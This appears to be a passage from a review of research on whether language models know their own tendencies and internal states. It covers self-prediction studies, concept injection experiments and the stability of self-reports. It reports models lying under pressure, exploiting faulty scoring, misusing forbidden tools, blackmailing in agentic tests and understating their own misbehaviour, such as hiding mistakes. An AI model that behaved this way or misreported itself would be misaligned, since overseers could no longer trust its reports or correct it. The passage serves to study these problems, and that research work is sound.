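Most of the questions so far have been about a single answer, but a developer is more likely to want to know about tendencies, such as how often a model gives in to users or lies under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied such tendencies with nine evaluations covering demographic bias, sycophancy, factual knowledge, exploiting a faulty scoring scheme, misuse of forbidden tools, lying under pressure, and agentic misbehaviour such as blackmail. Two of the nine used the same airline-service task, one counting policy violations and the other how often the model passed the customer to a human.

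The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the behaviour occurred in each. For sycophancy, a condition was an exam subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. They then used fifteen methods to predict these rates. The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, so a model that gave the same prediction for every condition scored zero.

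The study tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models. It counted each frontier model twice, with reasoning on and off, which made 12 entries in total. Blandfort and Pawar fixed their settings and wrote down their main expectations before scoring the held-back test data, which they did once.

Measured rates are uncertain, especially with only 20 questions per subject, so even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation it could reach, which they call the noise ceiling. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5, which means a ceiling below about 0.71, since the ceiling is the square root of the measurement's reliability. A low score in those cases might mean only that there was nothing stable to predict.

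| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the items but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
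| Other models, shown the items and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the items helped, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI agents in general didn't. The difference between the 0.24 for "you" and the 0.28 for AI agents in general is small enough to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for this difference, a range built to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, includes an advantage of at most about 0.03 for asking about the model itself.

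The 0.35 from other models' answers is a slightly unfair benchmark for the model, because it averages several models' answers, which evens out their individual errors. Scored one model at a time, the answers correlated 0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The 0.53 comes from actual measurements of other models under the same conditions, so it isn't a fair benchmark at all. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is shared by all the models.

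#### How much was there to know?

If all models behave alike, self-knowledge can't give any of them an advantage. For each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the share of the reliably measured variation that was specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − (0.6 / 0.9)², or about 0.56. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for factual knowledge, where the same subjects are hard for different models, to about 0.97 for policy violations in the airline task.

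A failure to beat outsiders on factual knowledge therefore means very little. A failure on the airline task would mean much more, but the model saw only the opening of a conversation that could run to 40 steps, so it may have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast. The same limit applies to all the agentic evaluations.

The demographic-bias test avoids both problems. The model saw everything relevant to each decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and the model-specific share was about 0.76. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.26 with its behaviour whether the questions were about the model itself or about AI agents in general. This is the most telling null result in the study, but the answers still had a correlation of 0.15 with the model's behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behaviour could predict. That could reflect a little self-knowledge,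 or the model may have read the items in a way that the other models' average didn't capture.

#### A flattering bias

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the evaluation and 9 points when they saw its items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they weren't simply giving low numbers to every question about themselves.

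The wording of the question may explain part of this. A model asked "would you?" often states a policy, "I would not", and answers 0%, whereas it tends to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. The lower answer is sometimes more accurate. For exploiting a scoring scheme, self-reports based on a description were only 2 points too low on average, while the answers about agents in general were 31 points too high. But for misuse of forbidden tools, self-reports were 42 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the two framings after seeing the test results, so it carries less weight than the comparisons they had planned. Even so, it is a reason to discount a model's assurance that it would never hide a mistake, even if the model repeats it twenty times.

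#### Single answers and tendencies

Frontier models' self-reports were no more accurate than those of smaller models, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement. Training didn't help much with tendencies either. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on the kind of question Binder and colleagues had used. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy about its individual answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

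Both studies could therefore be right. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's next answer is already present in its activations as it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the report. A rate across hundreds of situations, however, isn't present in any single run of the network. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they didn't examine any activations.

Training a model to predict one of its tendencies can also change that tendency. The model may then partly describe how it used to behave, so researchers have to measure its behaviour again before they score its predictions.

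### Letting models decline a question

Animals can't describe themselves, so researchers study their self-knowledge by giving them a perception or memory task of varying difficulty and letting them decline some trials. If an animal mostly declines the trials it would have got wrong, it may be sensing its own uncertainty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this idea for language models.

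In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is to get the team as many right answers as possible. The model first sees how well the teammate did on earlier questions. Ackerman has already tested the model separately on the new questions, so he can check whether it passes the teammate the ones it tends to get wrong. The model never has to state its confidence, which leaves less scope for stock phrases about uncertainty.

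A model could still do well by passing on every question that looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's length, topic and similar cues. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer. These controls account for some of the information an outsider could use to predict the model's mistakes, but they are a weaker test than training a second model to predict them.

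After these adjustments, many of the 17 models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before, but the correlation never exceeded about 0.3. Ackerman also compared the models' choices with how evenly they had spread their probabilities over the options in the earlier test, which is a more direct sign of uncertainty. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better, though few succeeded on all four sets of questions.

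The models often made poor use of whatever signal they had. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models were reluctant to pass at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team ever scored higher than the better partner would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Training can thus also distort how a model uses the option to pass, and a low score may reflect a reluctance to pass more than a lack of self-knowledge.

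Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, is closer to self-prediction. He tells a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, he compares the result with a version in which he tells the model that its earlier response was "lost in transmission".

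Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as much as they should have. Some might have done this by choosing less plausible options or by answering more randomly. Ackerman could rule out the alternative explanations he considered on both sets of questions only for GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1.

Ackerman can't exclude every surface cue. A developer might also have trained a model to identify the kinds of question it answers badly, and the model could then skip those without assessing whether it can answer the particular question.

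### What would a win over outsiders show?

A model that predicts its own behaviour better than a well-matched outsider has information that the outsider lacks, and can use it. This is enough for some purposes. For example, a developer who wants to know which questions a model will get wrong doesn't need to know how the model predicts this.

But even when a model predicts itself better than outsiders do, the result doesn't show how it does so. Binder and colleagues suggest that their models may simulate themselves, working out "Fuji" in the usual way and then taking its second letter. A person asked which animal they would name can do the same by silently naming one, without learning why that animal came to mind. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly interprets the self-prediction results as evidence that a model has privileged access to the concepts it has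 learned, but not that it is explicitly aware of how it processes them.

An exploratory result from Blandfort and Pawar shows how private information could affect an answer without being self-knowledge. They gave models factual questions and asked them to predict how well another named model would do. The predictions correlated more with the predicting model's own performance (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21). Reading the questions seems to have led the model to try answering them itself, and this influenced its prediction whichever model it was about. The finding is only suggestive, because it comes from the data they used to develop their methods, and a related self-advantage on the same evaluation disappeared in the test data. To find out whether a model computes something about its usual process as well as running it, experimenters have to intervene on its activations.

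## Can changing a model's internal state show that its reports track it?

Researchers usually have nothing to compare a model's description of its own internal state with. Concept injection avoids this problem by changing the state first, so the researchers know what there is to report.

### How to inject a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He started with 50 randomly selected words, including "bread", and took each through the same steps:

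1. He gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply. He then subtracted the model's average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is the pattern for bread.
2. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials.
3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, he added the bread pattern to the activations.
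4. He ran control trials with the same wording but no injection.

Suppose an activation pattern had only three numbers. If the request about bread gives (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the average for other words is (1.2, 0.5, −0.4), the bread pattern v is (0.8, 0, −0.6). The experimenter multiplies it by a chosen strength α and adds it to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

At a strength of 2, this means adding (1.6, 0, −1.2). Real patterns are much longer, with 4,096 numbers even in a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B. A weak injection may have no effect, while a very strong one makes the model write nonsense.

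### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey says a model shows introspective awareness if its description of its internal state meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning bread can work out from its own sentences that something is wrong, as any reader could.
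- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its own state before or while it reports it. If an injection forces out the word "love" after "I am thinking about", the sentence is true, but the model may have recognised nothing until the word appeared.

Injecting a concept into a model's internal state lets an experimenter test the accuracy and grounding of the model's reports, because the experimenter knows what the state contains and can see whether the reports change with it. Lindsey's evidence for internality is that Claude sometimes reported an injection at the start of its reply, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

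Lindsey didn't demonstrate metacognitive representation directly. He argued for it from the form of the question. An urge to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model needs another step to get from the urge to the answer. He allows that this step might register only that something was unusual.

### What Claude reported

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. When Lindsey injected a concept at a suitable strength about two-thirds of the way through the network, they detected and correctly named it about 20% of the time. Anthropic's production models, the versions it offers to users, gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

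Lindsey got the 20% rate at the best of the layers and strengths he tried, and he stresses that the model still usually fails. The two figures also make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". Suppose an experimenter injects a concept in half of all trials, and a model reports 20% of the injections and never gives a false alarm. A "yes" then proves that there was an injection, while a "no" lowers the chance of one only from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

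Even when a model correctly reports a change to its internal state, only part of the report may be grounded in that state. In one trial, Lindsey injected a pattern derived from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting, and added that it seemed "overly intense". The experiment supports the report that Claude detected something and that it was related to loudness. Lindsey says the rest may be embellishment, and that he can't verify the emotional reactions Claude described in some other trials.

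A second experiment tested whether models consult their internal states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in Claude's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually replied that it was an accident. If he injected the activation pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations before the planted answer, Claude more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no similar effect, which suggests that the model was checking the word against its earlier state.

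Claude's acceptance of the word depended on its internal state, but the same reply included a made-up reason why the word had come to mind. The experiment worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network and was ineffective at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey infers that several mechanisms are involved, so evidence for one kind of self-report doesn't automatically support another.

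### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether a model made more likely to mention a concept, such as bread, might claim a detection just as a way to bring it up. He told Claude Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming a detection, but it still reported one in 18% of 50 trials.

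A smaller model failed the check completely. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes injecting concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asking whether it had detected anything. The researchers compared the scores the network gives to "YES" and "NO" before it converts them into probabilities. Without an injection, the score for "NO" was 3.96 higher, which made "NO" about 52 times (e^3.96) as likely as "YES". They counted a detection whenever an injection moved this balance towards "YES". By this measure, the strongest injections at the earliest layer gave an accuracy of 97.3%, against 50% for chance.

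But the same injections had the same effect on factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At that layer and strength, they moved the balance towards "YES" by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely a general push towards "YES". Even with that push, the model would still have been about twice as likely to answer "NO" to the detection question, because a shift of 3.19 only reduces the lead of "NO" from 3.96 to 0.77. The 97.3% therefore measures the direction of the push, not how often the model would have claimed a detection.

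This doesn't explain Claude's results, since Claude passed the check. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that in larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, the push can depend on the wording of the question. Injections had little effect on answers to plain questions whose answer was clearly no. But when a question came with the same talk of injected thoughts, yes answers became common. At many layers, the models said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about themselves.

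Some layers did favour the question about the model itself. Even there, Qwen answered in 29% of trials at one setting that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of its coherent replies at that setting, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At these layers, it reported an injection in itself more often than it agreed to any of these absurd claims, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case for introspection on this difference. The proper baseline is therefore how often the model answers yes to a similar question when yes is clearly wrong. Control trials without an injection, in which neither of the large models gave any false alarms, can't measure this.

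#### Questions that a push can't answer

Hahami and colleagues also asked questions where a tendency to say yes wouldn't help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one it was. Llama 8B answered correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They moved the injection through all ten positions in the first test and swapped the strengths in the second, so a preference for a particular sentence or number can't explain the scores.

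The model succeeded only when the researchers injected the disturbance at early layers. When they injected it at layers 15 to 30 of the network's 32, the model compared strengths no better than chance. Attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another, responded to the disturbance at once. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 heads at layer 3 increased their attention most to the altered sentence. The answer took longer to form. In a version with five sentences, where guessing would score 20%, a readout of the model's provisional answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, the disturbance faded. A late injection leaves too few layers to turn the signal into an answer.

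Llama evidently has information about the disturbance and can use it in an answer, even though its yes-or-no reports were uninformative. Hahami and colleagues think it does this with the general-purpose mechanisms it uses for ordinary text, not with specialised ones for introspection. That makes it less clear what the model is reporting on. An injection at the first few layers changes a sentence before the network has processed it much, so the effect may resemble that of a strange word in the text. The model might also name whichever sentence attracts the most attention, whatever the question. An experimenter could test this by making the same injection and asking the model to pick any sentence.

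### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts to investigate whether noticing and naming come from the same process. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models could partly detect the injected concept, some of their wrong answers should be close to it in meaning, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things regardless of the concept. This may partly reflect which words a model produces by default. When prompted to "name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability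 of 97%. But Llama gives it only 0.01%, so the pattern is not yet fully explained.

Three further experiments separated noticing an injection from naming the injected concept. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept itself, so that a word such as "Bread" appeared as its own earlier reply. This improved naming more than noticing. Qwen's largest gain in naming was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in noticing was from 22.7% to 34.1%. The out-of-place word never caused the model to report an injection when there was none.

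In another experiment, they stopped injecting the pattern before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but mentioned the concept much less often when they had injected the pattern at middle or late layers. They also found that wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while right ones appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

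Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without identifying its content. While the injection continues, it also pushes the models to talk about bread, and if the push is strong enough, they eventually guess "bread". The injected state has then caused an accurate guess, but the guess doesn't depend on the model having recognised anything. Morris and Plunkett call this kind of shortcut "causal bypassing". It is the same problem as the forced word "love" in Lindsey's explanation of metacognitive representation.

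Lindsey had seen something similar when he injected random patterns that stood for no concept. Claude reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials and named words with no discernible connection. He suspected that Claude had made up the words, although it might really have detected the injection. Lederman and Mahowald also acknowledge that traces of a concept can persist after an injection stops and help to distinguish that concept from others on a list. But they think this doesn't show that the process behind the model's report can use those traces.

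Lederman and Mahowald still think that the models can introspect, and compare them to people in Nisbett and Wilson's account, who invent explanations for a real signal. Detecting the signal may be enough for a tampering alarm, but to answer questions in a welfare interview, or about hiding mistakes, a model has to identify the state, and Lederman and Mahowald found that the models were guessing at this.

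### Manipulating only the prompt

A model may detect that something is odd without detecting a change to its activations. In Lindsey's main experiment, "my activations were altered" and "something about this trial is unusual" are true on the same trials, so accuracy can't show which of them the model is responding to. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial to separate the two. In this "gaslight" condition, they left the activations alone but pushed the model towards a concept by inserting lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" just before the usual instructions.

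They first gave the models Lindsey's two options, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved much as Claude had, with a fair number of detections and very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But both models also frequently reported an injection on gaslight trials. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported one on any kind of trial, so it didn't reproduce the original effect.

Singh and colleagues then told the models that a third of trials involved an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third neither, and asked which kind each trial was. Llama's accuracy was near chance, and it chose "injection" disproportionately often. Qwen3 was strongly biased towards answering that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B had largely reproduced Claude's results with two options, but it too failed with three. Because the models were sensitive to wording, the researchers tried two versions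 of each prompt. Under both versions, every model that had succeeded with two options failed with three.

We would expect these results from a general sensitivity to irregular inputs and states. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack introspection. They also couldn't test the Claude models in Lindsey's study, because only Anthropic has access to those models' activations.

The failure with three options is hard to interpret because the gaslight text is visible in the prompt. A person could identify those trials by reading the prompt, without access to the model's internals. A model that doesn't label them as prompt manipulation may be failing to use the three options properly, in which case its errors on real injections are weaker evidence about introspection. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.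 For example, someone can know that they are irritable without knowing whether the cause is hunger or poor sleep.

Another of Lindsey's experiments provides some evidence that Claude can distinguish an injected concept from the text it is reading. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best at giving both the right sentence and the right word, and every model did well above chance, so the injection hadn't simply made them misread the sentence. But naming the word could again reflect a tendency to say it, and the models didn't have to distinguish an injected thought from one that a prompt had suggested.

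### Labels that an outsider can predict

Singh and colleagues also examined experiments that read a model's activations without changing them. Ji-An and colleagues had shown a model short sentences describing actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They used a probe to calculate a number from the model's activations for each sentence, and sorted the sentences into two groups by that number. In a new conversation, they showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label others. The model did well, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

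But they had trained the probe to distinguish ethical violations from acceptable actions. A model could therefore succeed by working out which label meant "wrong", which anyone could do from the sentences alone. To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe then sorted sentences into groups that no longer corresponded to right and wrong but still depended on the model's activations. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

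In another version, Ji-An and colleagues had grouped the sentences by a principal component, one of the directions in which the model's activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these groups from the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. Given as many examples as the model, the classifiers matched or exceeded its accuracy. Success in the original task therefore didn't require access to later activations.

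Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which used prompts that contradict something the model knows, for instance by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The study measured how strongly the true and false answers were present in the activations, and asked the model to predict which of three groups each measurement fell into. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the words "France" and "Rome", without showing it how the prompt had used them.

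| Measurement predicted | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of a classifier that saw two words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier tests whether someone could predict the groups without looking inside the model. It learned from 450 examples while the model saw only 30, which would make a comparison of their skill unfair but doesn't matter for this test.

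The shuffled labels are a harsher test than they may seem, because the model has to report an arbitrary combination of its activations. A system might have access to some of its states without being able to report every combination of them. A person can often tell that their heart is racing but couldn't report a random weighted sum of their nerve signals. Singh and colleagues therefore say only that the published results don't require privileged access, and that results from a better version of these experiments might.

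### The condition in symbols

An earlier version of the paper by Singh and colleagues expressed the requirement for privileged access formally. Let t be the input text, h(t) the hidden states that the model computes from it, and y the label that the model has to report. Mutual information, written I(a; b), measures how much knowing a reduces one's uncertainty about b. A suitable test has

I(t; y) low and I(h(t); y) high

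The label should be hard to predict from the text but easy to predict from the hidden states. If the text is enough to predict the label, a correct answer is not evidence that the model used private information.

No experiment that only reads activations could satisfy this condition if it is taken literally. With the model's weights fixed, the text determines the hidden states, and the hidden states determine the label y. Someone with the text, the weights and enough computing power could therefore work out y exactly. Singh and colleagues recognise that hidden states can't contain more information about a text than the text does. They take the condition to be about an outsider who has the text but not the model, and so can't recover what the model does with the text. In practice, a researcher can only try the best outside predictors available, and a better one may appear later.

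Concept injection avoids the difficulty. If the experimenter decides by coin toss whether to inject, the prompt is the same either way and contains no information about y. The activations do contain this information, so a model that beats the proper controls must have used them. Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the condition for privileged access by design. Their remaining objection is about what the model does with the information.

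### Monitoring a state or reacting to it

Singh and colleagues distinguish first-order representations, which concern the task or the text, from second-order ones, which concern the model's own representations. They describe a simple rule that flags tampering whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which would pass many injection tests without any second-order representation. This led them, in the earlier version of the paper, to the sweeping conclusion that behavioural observations are "inherently insufficient" for establishing introspection and that only evidence about the mechanism could do so.

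The August 2026 revision is less absolute and gives behavioural tests a larger role. It asks for experiments in which first-order and second-order accounts predict different results and, ultimately, for evidence about how the model works inside. If experimenters altered the activations without changing their overall size, a system following the simple rule would miss the change, but one that monitored its processing more generally might report it. Such reports alone could count against the simple rule, although another first-order rule might explain them.

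Passing the three-way test would not be enough to show monitoring, because a model could learn to recognise the typical signature of an injection without representing it as something that had happened to its own processing. Singh and colleagues suggest several further signs. An internal feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not only to one experimenter's method of injection. Other parts of the model should also use the feature as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge an answer when something has gone wrong. A researcher could disable the feature and check whether the hedging stops while the model's other abilities remain intact.

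Researchers can also change a model by training instead of by injection. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. Plunkett's team used a set-up like that of Atkinson and colleagues, training GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented characters with random, unstated preference weights. When asked in a separate conversation how much each factor mattered, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for characters left out of that training. Models without the original training couldn't guess the weights, so common sense about what people value doesn't explain the result.

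The reports depended on something the training had put into the model. But as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the training may have stored a fact about the preference alongside the preference itself. The model could then retrieve that fact without monitoring how it made the choice. If changing a model alters its reports, there is a causal link between the two, but several different processes inside the model could produce it.

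### Why replications disagree

Lederman and Mahowald reported detection rates of up to 31.7% on Llama 3.1 405B, which named the right concept in up to 12.9% of trials. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, reports a null result for the same model under Lindsey's stricter criterion. Its author tentatively concludes that the effect Lindsey measured comes from Anthropic's particular post-training.

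Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of their rates and told the grading model to be extremely lenient about whether a guess was correct. For Llama, they also kept only injection strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer. This is a reasonable way to find settings where the effect occurs, but it means the reported rates shouldn't be used to estimate how often the model would succeed in general.

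Another LessWrong post, *Introspection or entropy?*, attributes results from several open models to two side effects of the injection. First, the injection increases entropy, which means it spreads the model's probabilities more evenly over the possible answers and so weakens its usual "no". Second, traces of the concept leak into the context. The Llama post's author objects that this study included no Anthropic models and so can't show whether Anthropic's training makes a difference.

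Lindsey's comparisons suggest that training matters. Models with only pretraining gave many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also gave many false alarms, although others did better than the production versions of the same models. The explanation in the prompt matters too. When Lindsey left it out and asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness.

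A detection rate therefore depends on the combination of model, layer, injection strength, prompt and scoring rule. If a replication fails, the model may lack the ability, or the researcher may not have found the combination that brings it out. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of the second possibility. When models denied an injection that had taken place, their middle layers often leaned much further towards "yes" than in trials without an injection.

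### From planted states to ordinary ones

Lindsey cautions that injecting concepts puts models in a situation unlike any they encounter in training or deployment, and that it is unclear how the results carry over to normal use. A model that detects injected concepts because they are unusual might be unable to report a state that arose in the ordinary way. A model might also report ordinary states well but fail with injected ones because they resemble nothing it has learned to describe.

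A researcher could apply the method to the 20 questions about hiding a mistake by deriving a pattern from passages in which someone covers up an error, then injecting it while the model answers. If the answers changed from no to yes, that would show that they depend on something inside the model. But the pattern might just make the model produce text about covering things up, as the bread pattern makes it produce text about bread.

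The researcher would therefore also have to inject the pattern while the model did real work, and count how often it concealed a mistake. If the injection changed the model's answers but not how often it concealed mistakes, the answers would reflect an idea of concealment and not the disposition they describe. If stronger injections increased both admissions and concealment, that would be much better evidence that the reports track the disposition. An unrelated pattern of the same strength would have to change neither, since otherwise any disturbance might have the same effect.

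## Does a steady answer measure a steady internal state?

Most people who rely on a model's self-reports check them by asking the question again, perhaps in other words, rather than by examining the model's activations. They trust the answer more if it stays the same.

Suppose a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high. A woman who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and reads 72 each time. The scale is reliable, because its measurement repeats, but it isn't a valid measure of her weight. Stepping on it another hundred times wouldn't reveal the error. She would need a second scale or a known weight to find it. The scale is still valid for measuring changes in her weight. If she loses 3 kg, it will read 69.

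A scale stuck at 72 gives consistent readings, but it doesn't measure weight. A person whose weight stays the same can't tell from the readings whether the scale is stuck or responds to weight. The stuck scale is the greater worry with self-reports, because a model might repeat an answer that has nothing to do with its internal state.

### What robustness tests rule out

Researchers test the robustness of a self-report by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the answer changes too:

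- Repeated sampling puts the same question many times, to measure how much the answer depends on the random choice of tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so repetition shows almost nothing.
- Rewording checks whether the answer depends on one particular sentence.
- Reordering the questions checks whether earlier ones influence later ones.
- Pressure, such as a leading question or an insistent user, checks whether the model just agrees with whoever is asking.
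- A persona, such as "you are a Buddhist monk", checks how easily instructions override the answer. A change is harder to interpret here, since the model may only be playing the part.
- A new conversation checks whether the model was repeating something it had already said and could still see.

If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on whatever the researcher changed. This supports the claim that the model would answer similar questions in the same way, but a trained phrase would also stay the same. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of differently worded questions about hiding mistakes, always with the reply "No, I would tell you." The model learns to give that reply however someone asks. If some examples include a user who objects, it also learns to keep that reply under pressure. The model could then pass every test on the list, whether or not it hides mistakes while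 doing tasks.

### How steady the answers are

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (PERSIST; Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive of the stability tests described here. The researchers collected more than two million answers to the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire on broad personality traits such as extraversion, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. They asked the 71 questions in 250 different orders, mostly at a temperature of zero. They report 25 open models in the abstract but list 29 models in the methods, including two Claude models that they used only to study reasoning.

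Even models with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had standard deviations (a measure of spread) above 0.3 on a 5-point scale. A model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so a value of about that size can come from an occasional one-point change. Larger models' answers varied less but were also more extreme, and a model that nearly always answers 5 has little room to vary.

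Reasoning before answering might have steadied the models' answers, but it made them vary more. Keeping earlier questions and answers in view made the four largest models in that comparison more consistent, but made the 19 smaller ones less so. Rewriting the items to suit language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", didn't make the answers steadier either. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, but they tested only questionnaire answers, which they acknowledge may not reflect what the models do.

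Other researchers have found self-reports to be very stable. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues built the Pinocchio Inventory, a questionnaire based on patterns in how models answer human questionnaires (*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, 2026). It has two 24-item scales. Scale A covers distress, loss of control, flaws and risky ambitions, with items such as "my emotions get out of control". Scale B covers warmth, absorption and meaning, with items such as "even little things can make me happy".

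Plisiecki and colleagues gave 41 models three versions of the inventory that shared no sentences. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across versions. Scores on the original items correlated at 0.93 with those from eight months earlier.

These results are compatible with the instability that Tosato and colleagues found. Tosato's team measured how single answers vary within a model, while Plisiecki's team averaged 24 answers and compared models. If each answer varies independently with an SD of 0.3, the average of 24 has an SD of 0.3 / √24, or about 0.06. A researcher could therefore reliably find that one model describes itself as warmer than another, even if either model might change its answer to a given question.

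Questionnaire studies also report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items on a scale agree. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r between them:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 24 items and an average correlation of only 0.3 between them, alpha is 7.2 / 7.9, or about 0.91. Across the 41 models, the Pinocchio scales had alphas of 0.82 to 0.94. But answers can correlate for an irrelevant reason, such as a model's habit of saying yes to everything. Plisiecki and colleagues found that raw scores correlated at about 0.6 with a measure of that habit.

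### Training can make the answers steady

The same researchers then gave the final inventory to 206 open models, including 67 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. Scale B scores rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was positive for all 11 organisations that made the models. Scale A scores rose by only 0.04 on average, but individual changes ranged from −0.39 to +0.41. In one Qwen model, post-training cut the Scale A score from 0.47 to 0.08.

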